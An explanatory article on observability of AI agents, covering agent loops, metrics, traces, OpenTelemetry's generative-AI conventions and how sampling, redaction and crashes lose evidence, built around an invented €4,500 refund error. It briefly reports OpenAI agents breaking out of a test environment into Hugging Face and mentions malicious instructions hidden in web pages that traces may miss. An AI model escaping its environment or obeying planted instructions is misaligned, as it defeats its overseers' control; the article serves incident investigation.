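# Observability of AI systems: metrics, traces and deterministic replay in the investigation of incidents

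## What is there to observe when an AI agent runs?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions the model requests, feeds back the results and calls the model again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. When an agent does something harmful or strange, investigators work from the data the system emitted while it ran, known as telemetry. Engineers call a system observable to the extent that an outsider can work out from its telemetry what it did and why. According to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, a program is properly instrumented when its developers need to add nothing more to troubleshoot a problem. This standard is especially demanding for incidents, because nobody can add a measurement to a run that is over.

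### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first converts the request's text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces output tokens one at a time, picking each at random from a probability distribution, and software converts them back into text. That text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, an action outside the model such as running a command or querying a database. If it is a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the result to everything it sent before, and sends it all to the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out that nothing guarantees this will happen, so builders add limits on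 turns, money or time.

A model's context is everything it receives in one call, and the user's own words are often a small part of it. In Bolin's example, the user types a single sentence asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex places a description of the file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user or the project, and the current working directory before that sentence. OpenAI's server then adds a system message, definitions of the available tools and base instructions in front of all that. The model responds with a request to print the README. The second call contains all of the first, plus the request and the contents of the file. Each later prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the only information the model has from earlier calls is what the program sends back.

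Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex deals with this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length. After that, the context no longer contains everything that happened in the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes this working context from the session history, the full transcript kept outside the prompt. To explain why an agent ignored an instruction at step 200, an investigator needs to know whether the instruction was still in the context at that step.

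The program around the model is called the harness, or the scaffold by some writers. Shah and Kathrotia define it as all the code that executes between model calls. This code runs the tools, formats their results, assembles the next prompt and compacts the history. Engineers do most of their recording in the harness because the model's inputs and requested actions pass through it. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents are built, this recording usually produces a log of each call, traces that link an action to what led to it, and aggregate figures such as error rates.

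However, the harness has access to only part of what happens in a run. Codex runs on the user's machine, but the model runs on OpenAI's servers, which assemble the final prompt. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a summary of the model's reasoning text (what the model writes before it answers or acts) and an encrypted version of that text, which the server can decrypt. The organisation that builds or operates an agent (the deployer) may therefore have a less complete record than the company that runs the model (the provider).

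A transcript is the full text of one run: the inputs, the reasoning text where it is available, the tool calls and their results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call it a trajectory and argue that many failures are visible nowhere else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. But engineers who run ordinary web services use "trace" for a record that may contain hardly any of the text, and the difference matters a great deal after an incident. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, as investigators need to do. A flight-booking agent may end with a message confirming the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

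### An invented example: the €4,500 refund

The following case is invented. An online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. It has two tools: `get_order` looks up an order, and `issue_refund` pays back an amount in euros. The shop has recently added a supplier whose system lists prices in cents. For orders from that supplier `get_order` returns the bare figure in cents, with no unit; for all other orders it returns euros. A customer asks for a refund on an order from the new supplier that cost €45, and gives the order number but not the price. The run goes like this:

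1. The model receives the shop's instructions, the two tool definitions and the customer's message. It requests `get_order`.
2. The harness runs `get_order`, which returns "4500".
3. The model receives all of the above plus the result. It requests `issue_refund` with the amount 4500.
4. The harness runs `issue_refund`, which pays out €4,500 and returns a success code.
5. The model receives the success code and writes to the customer that the refund is on its way.

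The run makes three model calls and two tool calls. All five succeed technically, but the shop loses €4,455. A conventional program often throws an exception at the point where it fails. Huo and colleagues observe that an agent can fail silently, making a bad decision early on whose consequences appear many steps later. Here the wrong payment comes two steps after the misleading figure, but the gap can be far wider in a long run.

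Testing could have caught the error only if the test set had included an order from the new supplier. The €4,500 refund would then have failed a check like the one in Anthropic's guide, where a sample evaluation for a refund agent requires the amount to be no more than 100. But anyone who had known to add such an order would probably have fixed the unit.

### Whether the service is healthy, and what an investigator asks instead

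Most monitoring exists for the people who keep a service running. In an August 2026 post, CNCF, an industry foundation for cloud software, listed their everyday questions, which are whether the service is up, how fast it responds and whether there are errors. On the day of the bad refund, the shop's monitoring would have shown that the service was up and responding at its usual speed, with no errors.

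According to the same post, such questions are not enough for agents, which tend to loop, waste tokens or produce output that looks plausible but is subtly wrong. CNCF's main advice is to watch cost, since a sudden rise almost always means a bug. This is good advice for catching loops, but it would not have helped the shop, whose bad refund took three model calls, the same number as a correct one. The other signals CNCF recommends, including repeated identical tool calls, model error rates and slow approvals, would not have risen either. A chart of refund amounts might have shown a jump, if the shop had kept one.

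A broader measure of health is reliability, which OpenTelemetry defines as whether a service does what its users expect. In its example, a shop that is up 100% of the time is still unreliable if it does not always put black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. The refund agent is unreliable by the same standard. To measure reliability, however, someone has to specify beforehand what a wrong result looks like, and the shop running the agent had no reason to anticipate an error involving cents.

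Investigators start with one known bad result and try to find out what happened, why, and whether it would happen again.

To say what happened, the shop has to establish the sequence of actions and their effects: which order the agent looked up, what the lookup returned, what amount the agent requested and whether the money left the account. The transcript covers most of this, and the bank statement covers the last part. The shop also has to establish the incident's scope. If the supplier joined three weeks ago, the shop will want to find every refund on that supplier's orders since then, and no single transcript contains them all.

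The refund, like most incidents, had more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts these into system factors (training, standing instructions, the harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors (flaws in how the agent understands, decides or acts). The refund involved all three: the harness did not compare the refund with what the customer had paid, the order tool supplied a number with no unit, and the model treated the number as euros without checking. The categories are meant to help find a remedy, so it matters little if a fault fits two of them.

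The transcript contains "4500" but doesn't show that the supplier meant cents, so somebody has to look that up in the supplier's documentation or ask the supplier. This is why Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have system documentation and information about the tools as well as activity logs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and reached the compatible conclusion that a detailed log does not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

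The reason for a bad action matters more when the action looks deliberate. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. The post says that researchers who investigated such cases have mostly found benign explanations. An auditor who saw only a payment of €4,500 might suspect fraud, or suspect that the customer had hidden an instruction in the message. The "4500" in the tool result makes a unit error much more likely, but only a test can show whether the model would have paid €45 if the result had read "4500 cents".

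The hardest of these questions to answer from records is whether the error would happen again, because the records describe only a run that is over. Model outputs vary between runs, so the same order might yield a correct refund tomorrow. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which will succeed three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. If the shop tests its agent by repeating the request three times, an agent that still gets the refund wrong one time in four would therefore pass about 42% of the time.

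The shop also has to ask whether similar errors could recur after a repair. It might add a unit to the tool result, convert all prices to euros or cap refunds at the price paid, and each repair would prevent a different range of errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has asked for this kind of check on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR then proposed that investigators of serious incidents establish whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Investigators would need complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved.

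### Four kinds of record

A metric is a number aggregated over many events, such as an error rate or the count of refunds per hour. A trace follows one request and consists of spans, one for each operation. Each span has a start, an end, some attributes and a pointer to the operation that caused it, so the spans form a tree. How much a trace adds to the metrics depends on content capture, which means storing the text of prompts, outputs and tool results as well as their sizes and timings. The tracing layer in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records which tool ran, with an optional short preview of its arguments and an optional hash, a fingerprint that can't be directly turned back into the text. If a shop's agent called `issue_refund` with the argument 4500, a trace with only the hash would show that the tool ran but not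 the figure.

*Transect* (2026), which presents a software package for analysing transcripts, cautions that transcripts help reviewers understand how a run unfolded, but that separating the effects of the model from those of its set-up takes further evidence. A replayable recording also keeps every response that the harness received from the model and the outside world, so engineers can run the harness again on those responses without calling either. They can also restore the run up to a chosen step, change one thing, and let the live model continue.

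One system can keep several of these at once. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test environment in which agents attempt AI research, streams live traces during runs of 12 to 24 hours and stores full transcripts afterwards. It also connects to a tool for counterfactual replay, which means changing something in a finished run to see what follows.

| Record | Is the service healthy? | What happened? | Why did it happen? | Would it happen again? |
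|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Yes, for whatever someone chose to count | Only that a total changed | No | Only how often a counted event has recurred so far |
| Trace of one request | In part: delays and errors in that request | Order, timing and status of the five calls; the amount only with content capture | Can narrow the search to a step | No |
| Transcript | No | What the model received and wrote, but not independent proof that the money moved | Suggests causes to test | No: one run gives no rate |
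| Replayable recording | No | The same, plus what the harness did between calls | Allows a test: change one thing and let the live model continue | Only with repeated fresh calls to the model |

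## How do metrics differ from a trace of one request?

The simplest metric is a counter, a number that only goes up. Each time the refund agent's harness calls `issue_refund`, it adds one to a counter. Monitoring software reads the counter every few seconds and works out refunds per hour from the differences. An error rate is one counter divided by another, such as failed tool calls over all tool calls.

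A histogram counts how many measurements fall into each of several ranges, such as how many runs took under two seconds, two to five seconds, or longer. Monitoring software estimates percentiles from those counts. If the 95th percentile of latency is eight seconds, 95% of runs took eight seconds or less.

Engineers can split a metric by attaching labels. CNCF recommends tracking success and failure rates by tool name. Without that label, if an agent calls two tools equally often, and one fails 10% of the time while the other never fails, the metric shows only a combined error rate of 5%, which is not the rate of either tool.

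### What aggregation removes

Suppose the shop's agent pays 2,000 refunds in a day, 1,999 of them for €45 and one for €4,500. The error rate stays at zero, even for each tool separately, the latency percentiles do not change, and the median refund is still €45. Only the mean moves:

(1,999 × €45 + €4,500) / 2,000 ≈ €47.23

Real refunds vary. If their standard deviation is €30, chance alone moves the daily mean by about €0.67 (30 divided by the square root of 2,000), so someone might notice a rise of €2.23. But a sale, or a change in what customers return, could easily cause the same rise.

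Even an analyst who noticed the rise could not work out the individual refunds from the mean. A day of 2,000 refunds of €47.23 each would have the same mean, as would many other combinations, and the harness discarded the individual amounts when it added them up.

Percentiles lose information, so averaging the percentiles of separate servers doesn't give the percentile for all their runs. Suppose the shop runs its agent on two servers. One handles 1,900 runs with a 95th percentile of 4 seconds, and the other handles 100 runs with a 95th percentile of 20 seconds. The average of the two figures is 12 seconds, which may be far from the 95th percentile of all 2,000 runs. Engineers can add together histograms that use the same ranges, which is one reason they store histograms and compute percentiles afterwards.

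The shop could label every refund with the identifier of its run, but this would create too many series in its metrics. A monitoring system stores a separate series of numbers for each combination of label values. Two tools and two outcomes make four series, but a label for the run adds new series every time a customer writes in. CNCF warns that thousands of agent sessions a day would produce enough series to crash the metrics server. It advises engineers to use only labels with few possible values, such as tool and agent names, and to leave the details of each session to traces or logs.

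Metrics also have advantages over traces. A histogram with ten ranges takes up the same space for 2,000 refunds as for two million, so a company can count every event, whereas many companies keep only a sample of their traces. Metrics are also quick to compute, which makes them suitable for alerts. The shop could have caught the bad refund within a minute if it had kept a histogram of refund amounts with a range for amounts above €1,000, and an alert for whenever the count in that range rose. It had no such range because nobody had thought to ask how many refunds were that large.

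### Three bugs at Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more serious version of this problem. In the late summer of 2025, three overlapping faults occurred in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's Claude models for customers, and each fault spoiled only some responses.

| Fault | Began | Responses affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some short requests to servers configured for very long contexts | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
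| Misconfigured servers gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare | 25 August | Some responses from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, such as English answers with Thai characters in them | 2 September |
| A compiler bug could make the most probable token disappear from consideration | 25 or 26 August (the post gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

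Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, it announced in an incident report on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

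Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The small share of bad responses would have made it hard to detect in any case. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions where the model normally passes 80%, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the score drops by 0.64 points, about half the standard error. The evaluations may also have missed the routing fault because they did not always go through the same systems as customers' requests. Anthropic's promised remedies include running evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

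The percentage of bad requests is also a poor guide to how many people were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵ chance, or about 30%, of having at least one misrouted. The requests were not independent, however. Once a wrong server had handled a user's request, the system was likely to send the follow-ups there too, so some users were affected far more than the overall percentage suggests.

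On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault much more common. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but the company did not immediately connect them to the change. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random deterioration. Users helped to separate the faults by reporting specific changes and sending examples. Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when its engineers can read users' conversations, so the engineers often could not examine the bad responses.

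In the post, Anthropic blames noisy evaluations but does not describe how its operational metrics behaved, so the post is only indirect evidence about dashboards. A count of short requests that arrived at long-context servers might well have exposed the first fault quickly. For the second fault, Anthropic added a similar check, which tests for unexpected characters each time it deploys new software. Like the shop's €1,000 range, such a check is easy to specify once somebody has seen the failure.

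### How a trace joins the records of one request

Google's engineers had run into the limits of aggregate figures long before, when investigating slow searches. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, so an engineer who looked only at the overall latency might know that searches were slow, but not which service was at fault. In *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) described the system Google built to find out. They acknowledged earlier research systems with similar ideas, notably Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace, but Dapper had by then been running across nearly all of Google for more than two years. OpenTelemetry uses the same basic model of traces and spans today.

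Dapper gives each request a trace identifier and each span within it a span identifier. Every span except the first, called the root span, also carries the identifier of its parent. Software can then pick the spans with the same trace identifier from all those that thousands of machines have written, and assemble them into a tree using the parent identifiers.

Tracing a request requires its identifiers to reach every machine that handles part of it. Dapper keeps the current identifiers in a small container called the trace context. When one program calls another over the network, the library that makes the call sends the identifiers with it. The receiving program opens a new span and records the caller's span as its parent. If a program postpones some work, the library stores the context with the postponed task. Passing the context along in these ways is called context propagation. Web services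 commonly do it with an extra line in each request, the `traceparent` header, which follows the W3C Trace Context standard.

An alternative was to record only when each message was sent and received, and to infer statistically which messages belonged to the same request. This requires no changes to the programs, but Sigelman and colleagues point out that it needs more data to be accurate enough. Google could use the more exact method with little work because nearly all its programs used the same few libraries. Once Dapper's developers had changed those libraries, most programmers did not need to do anything.

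A trace has a gap wherever a program fails to pass the context on. At Google, 40 C++ applications and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, needed some manual work to prevent this, and a few others used communication libraries that Dapper did not cover. Agent traces can have similar gaps. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside software, and a tool server that ignores the context will start a separate trace. Some companies also route all their model traffic through a gateway, a server between their applications and the models. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the gateway can record every model call that passes through it, but not the agent's local tools or planning steps, so someone has to add instrumentation for those to the harness.

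### The refund as a span tree

A trace of the €4,500 refund might look like this, with short identifiers for legibility. The timings are invented, like the rest of the case.

```
span                                   id   parent   start    end
invoke_agent refund_agent              a1   none     0.00 s   5.30 s
├─ chat model-x                        b1   a1       0.02 s   1.40 s
├─ execute_tool get_order              b2   a1       1.41 s   1.60 s
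│  └─ GET /orders (order service)      c1   b2       1.43 s   1.58 s
├─ chat model-x                        b3   a1       1.61 s   3.02 s
├─ execute_tool issue_refund           b4   a1       3.03 s   3.47 s
│  └─ POST /refunds (payment service)  c2   b4       3.05 s   3.45 s
└─ chat model-x                        b5   a1       3.48 s   5.28 s
```

The harness writes six of these spans. The order service and the payment service write the other two, using the identifiers the harness sent them. Their clocks may differ from the harness's clock by more than the few hundredths of a second that matter here. Dapper's tools limit the error by using the fact that a server cannot receive a request before the caller sends it, and the caller cannot receive the response before the server sends it. The server's span must therefore fit inside the caller's.

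An engineer who wanted to speed up the agent could see from this tree that the three model calls take 4.59 of the 5.30 seconds, so a faster order database would make hardly any difference. An investigator could see that the agent looked up an order, made no further check before it requested the payment, and received a response from the payment service less than half a second later. But a correct refund of €45 would have produced the same eight spans with much the same timings.

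Google built its tracing system, Dapper, with engineers working on performance in mind. Sigelman and colleagues report that engineers also used it to find faults, but that it was generally more useful for performance problems. The team behind a service that reviews advertisements estimated that Dapper's data had helped it reduce latency by two orders of magnitude. An average span took up 426 bytes. Dapper stored the name of each remote procedure that a program called, but not the data the program sent, because this might include information that the engineers working on performance had no right to see. Programmers could add their own notes to a span, and 90% of traces had at least one such note.

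### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

Programs that trace language models can all send their data in OpenTelemetry's format and still use different names for the same field. A search for every call to a certain model will then miss calls from programs that store the model's name in a different field. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this with semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for telemetry fields. In the conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, recounts how the conventions for generative AI came about. In 2023 and early 2024, several tracing tools invented their own names. OpenTelemetry formed a working group in early 2024, but the first versions of the conventions were sparse and didn't cover agents or tools. Groves considers version 1.37, from mid-2025, the first adequate specification.

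OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers metrics, events (single records with a timestamp), spans for model operations and spans for agents. Three types of span matter most for the refund, and the tree above uses their names:

- `invoke_agent`, followed by the agent's name, covers one invocation of the agent. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, it should include the agent's version and an identifier for the conversation where these are available.
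- A model call takes the name of the operation and the model, for example `chat gpt-4`.
- `execute_tool` covers one use of a tool. Greptime (2026), in a history of the conventions, notes that version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the span's name.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the attributes of a model call's span and gives each one a requirement level. Instrumentation must always record the required attributes, must record the conditionally required ones in specified circumstances, and should record the recommended ones. It leaves out the opt-in ones unless somebody switches them on. The table applies some of these levels to the second model call in the refund, in which the model reads "4500" and requests the payment.

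| Attribute | Value in the refund | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | the company that runs the model | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | model-x | Conditionally required |
| `error.type` | absent, since nothing failed | Conditionally required |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | model-x-2026-08 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1,150 | Recommended |
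| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 24 | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | the model stopped in order to call a tool | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | the customer's message and the result "4500" | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | the request to refund 4500 | Opt-in |

Under the conventions, instrumentation records by default both the model that the harness requested and the model that responded, so an investigator can tell whether the provider served a different version on the day of the incident. It also records the finish reason, which can show that the model hit a length limit before completing its output, and the token counts. These counts normally grow from one call to the next, so a sudden drop suggests that the harness compacted the conversation.

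However, the figure 4500 appears only in the last two rows. System instructions and tool definitions are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be very long. The harness may also filter or shorten messages, so a team that has switched on content capture may still not have the full text.

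The default of not recording text is reasonable for most software. The monitoring company OpenObserve says that engineers can usually debug a slow database query without reading the data in the rows, but usually need to read the prompt and output to debug a bad response from a language model. The conventions keep this text out of the record to protect privacy, so a shop that installs the instrumentation and changes nothing will have a tree for each refund it traces, but not the amount refunded. To have the text for an investigation, the shop must decide to store it before the incident, when it has little reason to do so.

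The conventions also define metrics. According to Wang, these include token usage, the duration of operations, and, for streamed output, the time until the first piece arrives and the time for each later piece. These metrics measure cost and speed. To record the quality of the output, a team can use a standard event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, to store a score and an explanation and link them to the response. OpenTelemetry does not calculate the score. If the shop wrote its own test for whether a refund exceeded the price paid, it could store the result with the model call that requested the refund.

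### Are the conventions stable?

There has been some confusion about whether OpenTelemetry's GenAI semantic conventions are stable, meaning that engineers can rely on their names not to change. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, dated 22 June 2026, that OpenTelemetry had stabilised them that month.

The project's own documents do not support this. In April 2026 its specification pages were labelled "Development", as was every attribute specific to generative AI. Only a few general-purpose attributes, such as `error.type`, were stable. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the conventions on 5 May, and the old page now contains only OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, which directs readers there. Wang checked the new repository on 21 August and found the conventions still labelled "Development", with no official release.

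Shah's report was therefore wrong when it appeared, and the conventions were still not stable two months later. The most likely explanation is that he mistook the move for a declaration of stability, since Wang dates the move to June. Shah's sample code also uses the attribute `gen_ai.system`, which, according to Greptime, `gen_ai.provider.name` had already replaced in version 1.37.

That change of name shows why the status matters for an investigation. Suppose the shop upgraded its instrumentation halfway through the three weeks it had been handling the new supplier's orders. A search on the new name would return only the later half of the traces, with no warning that the rest existed. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, existing instrumentation should not switch to the new names by default, so that upgrades do not break people's dashboards. Two programs can therefore both follow the guidance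 and use different names.

Tracing libraries also depart from the conventions. In May 2026 Groves ranked more than a dozen of them. The ranking is one engineer's opinion, but the defects he reports are specific enough for others to check. One library sent every value as text, including the token counts. Two replaced the standard names with their own before the data reached storage. OpenLIT, which he rated highly, recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans. In the refund tree, this would have removed the separate timings for `get_order` and `issue_refund`. Groves also warns that a mismatched name produces a zero on a dashboard and no error message, and he recommends that teams inspect the raw spans before trusting them. Teams that expect to rely on traces after an incident should do this beforehand.

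### What a tree of calls cannot express

Even a complete, correctly named trace omits some information, because each span has only one parent. Sigelman and colleagues described two consequences in 2010. If a program combines several requests into one disk write, only one of them appears responsible for the work. A request may also be slow only because it was queued behind others, which its own trace will not show.

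With agents, an investigator also wants to know what information led to a call, but the parent pointer records only which operation made it. In the refund tree, the three model calls, `get_order` (b2) and `issue_refund` (b4) all have the agent's root span as their parent. The amount in b4 came from the result of b2, by way of the model call b3, but the only connection the tree records between b2 and b4 is their order. This hardly matters in a run of five steps, where anyone can guess the connection.

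This limitation of the trace tree matters more in long runs, because any tool result still in the context might have influenced any later action. One could try to repair the tree by drawing a line from each result to every model call that had it in context. In a run with 200 tool calls, each followed by a model call, this would take 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100 lines if the harness never compacts the context. The lines would correctly show which results were available to each call, but not which ones the model used.

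Memory creates the same problem across separate runs. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes for later. On Monday, while handling an order from the new supplier, it writes that this supplier's prices are in euros. On Thursday, for a different customer, it reads the note and pays out a hundred times too much. The two runs have different trace identifiers, so the cause of Thursday's error is in a trace that an investigator has no reason to open. Wang lists memory operations among those the conventions now define, so Thursday's trace may well include a span for reading the note, but that span does not identify the run that wrote it. OpenTelemetry allows a span to link to spans in other traces, so an engineer could have the memory store keep the writer's identifiers with every note and add the link when another run reads it.

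A program that reads data can link its trace to the writer's only if it can identify the writer. With an ordinary shared file, it often can't. The writer might have been another agent, a scheduled job or an employee with a text editor, and none of them would normally have left a trace identifier in the file. Agents that communicate through shared infrastructure can therefore influence one another while their traces remain separate. To connect the traces, an investigator has to compare what one agent wrote with what another read, which requires the text of both and a record of when each agent accessed the file.

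## What is lost before a trace is stored, and why does it matter?

An investigator can read only the spans of a trace that have moved from the harness's memory into a database, and many never do. Software may discard the span for the bad payment, `execute_tool issue_refund`, before it starts, leave out its contents while it is open, lose it in a queue or delete it on arrival. The agent keeps running normally in each case, so the shop may not notice until somebody looks for the span.

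### Head sampling

In head sampling, the tracing library decides at random whether to keep a request's trace when the request begins. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification, the library decides just before it creates a span. At that point it has little more than the trace identifier, the span's name and any attributes the program has already supplied, so it can't take into account whether the request will go wrong.

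One of OpenTelemetry's samplers treats the last 56 bits of the trace identifier as a random number and keeps the trace if that number reaches a threshold. The library sends this decision to the next program as a "sampled" flag, along with the identifiers, so that every program keeps or drops the same traces.

By default, OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace they start, but they follow the sampling flag on a trace that another program started. Suppose the shop's website starts a trace for each customer message and keeps 1% of them, a rate someone chose years ago for page views. The refund agent gets its requests from the website, so it discards 99% of its spans, even though nobody configured sampling for the agent.

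Typical rates are even lower. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a paper on tracing rare failures, reports that the tracing system Jaeger keeps 0.1% of traces by default and that some production systems keep as few as 0.001%.

Google's Dapper initially kept one trace in 1,024, mainly to avoid slowing services down. When its developers traced every request in a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%. At one request in 16, the increase was within experimental error. Dapper discarded more traces before they reached the central database, to limit storage. Even with the initial sampling, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and users wanted it kept for at least two weeks.

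The Dapper paper argues that sampling rarely misses anything important in busy services, where a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. It acknowledges that quieter services could miss important events, and describes a scheme, then being introduced, that aimed for a fixed number of traces per unit of time instead of a fixed percentage. It says a service with dozens of requests per second could trace them all without too much overhead. The shop's agent handles only 2,000 refunds a day, or one every 43 seconds, so Dapper's reasons for sampling hardly apply to it.

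### The odds of keeping an incident

If the shop samples 1% of traces, there is a 99% chance that it has no trace of the €4,500 refund. Many incidents span several traces, because each new message from a customer may start one, as may a tool server that ignores the trace context. Suppose an incident spans 12 traces and the software samples each independently:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

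P(all survive) = 0.01¹² = 10⁻²⁴

When anything survives at all, there is a 95% chance that it is a single trace out of the 12.

The probabilities change if one sampling decision covers a whole agent run. If all 12 traces belong to one run, the investigator has a 1% chance of getting all of them and a 99% chance of getting none. An incident that involves several runs falls in between.

| How the software samples the 12 traces | At least one survives | All survive |
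|---|---|---|
| Each trace independently | 11% | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Three runs of four traces, one decision per run | 3% | 10⁻⁶ |
| One run, one decision | 1% | 1% |

The average number of surviving traces is 0.12 in every row. An investigator is usually better off with one sampling decision per run, because a single trace out of 12 may well omit the cause. Engineers can do this by basing the decision on an identifier for the run instead of the trace. OpenTelemetry's format also lets a program attach its own random value to a trace, so a harness could give every trace in a run the same value.

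Sampling is a sound way to estimate latency, even at 1%. Over three weeks the shop handles 42,000 refunds and keeps about 420 traces. If 5% of the traced runs took longer than eight seconds, the standard error of that figure is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 420), or about 1.1 percentage points. The error depends mainly on how many traces the shop keeps and hardly at all on the sampling rate. This is why one trace in 1,024 was enough for Google's busiest services.

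The same method cannot reliably establish whether a particular event happened. To estimate how many €4,500 refunds there were, an analyst would count those in the sample and multiply by 100. If there was exactly one, the estimate has a 99% chance of being 0 and a 1% chance of being 100. Both values are wrong, even though the estimate is unbiased because its average is 1.

### What can go missing from an open span

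If head sampling keeps the trace, the library creates the `issue_refund` span and the harness begins to fill it in. The refund amount is lost at this point unless the shop has switched on content capture.

Even with content capture on, a trace may omit some text because, as OpenTelemetry warns, prompts and outputs can be larger than monitoring products accept. If the harness records only the first 1,000 characters of each message and an agent reads a long web page with a malicious instruction at the bottom, the model receives the instruction but the trace does not contain it. The number of items in a span can also be limited. OpenTelemetry's default maximum is 128 events per span, so a team that logs every step of a long run as an event on one span may have only the first 128. The library counts the events it discards but does not keep their contents.

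Redaction deliberately removes sensitive data, but a crude filter can also remove evidence. CNCF recommends redacting tool outputs before logging them, because a log that contains passwords or personal data becomes a liability. Suppose the shop masks every number with four or more digits to hide card and order numbers. The filter would leave the "45" in a normal refund readable but mask "4500" in both the result of `get_order` and the payment request.

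Timestamps may be missing too. Every span has a start time and an end time, but in OpenTelemetry's examples the messages inside a span have no times of their own. If the shop stores its conversations without the spans, it will have the messages in order but won't know when each one arrived. It may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up a price before or after the supplier changed it. Performance is no reason to leave timestamps out. Zhang and colleagues found that their software took about eight nanoseconds to write a small record with a timestamp and about four without one.

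### Queues and crashes

A span can be exported only once it ends. OpenTelemetry's batching processor puts finished spans in a queue in memory and by default sends them every five seconds, or sooner if 512 are waiting. The queue holds 2,048 spans, and once it is full the library drops any more that arrive.

A refund run adds only six spans to the queue, so the shop is unlikely to fill it. But suppose a harness runs 500 agents in parallel and each finishes one span a second. If the database stops responding, the queue will fill in about four seconds. The library allows 30 seconds for each attempt to send a batch, and drops the batch if the export fails.

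CNCF recommends buffering spans in memory so that agents never have to wait for the monitoring system. If the tracing database is unreachable, a company then loses telemetry but its service stays up. Most companies would ordinarily want this, but it means that spans go missing when the network or the machines have problems, which may be the same problems that investigators are trying to explain. Unlike the loss from head sampling, this loss is not random, so it can also bias estimates.

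A crash can erase all of the agent's own spans. Suppose the harness crashes 3.2 seconds into the refund, after sending the payment request but before the response arrives. The root span and the `issue_refund` span are still open, so the library never exports them. The three finished spans are probably still queued in the harness's memory, in which case they are lost too. The order service and the payment service run on other machines and export their spans as usual. The investigator therefore finds a `GET /orders` and a `POST /refunds` whose parent spans are not in the database. The money has left the account, but no surviving span shows which model or tool call was responsible.

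In a long run, most spans will have reached the database before a crash. But the root span stays open until the run ends, so if the harness crashes in the eleventh hour of a 12-hour run, the trace will lack the span that should have recorded the agent's version.

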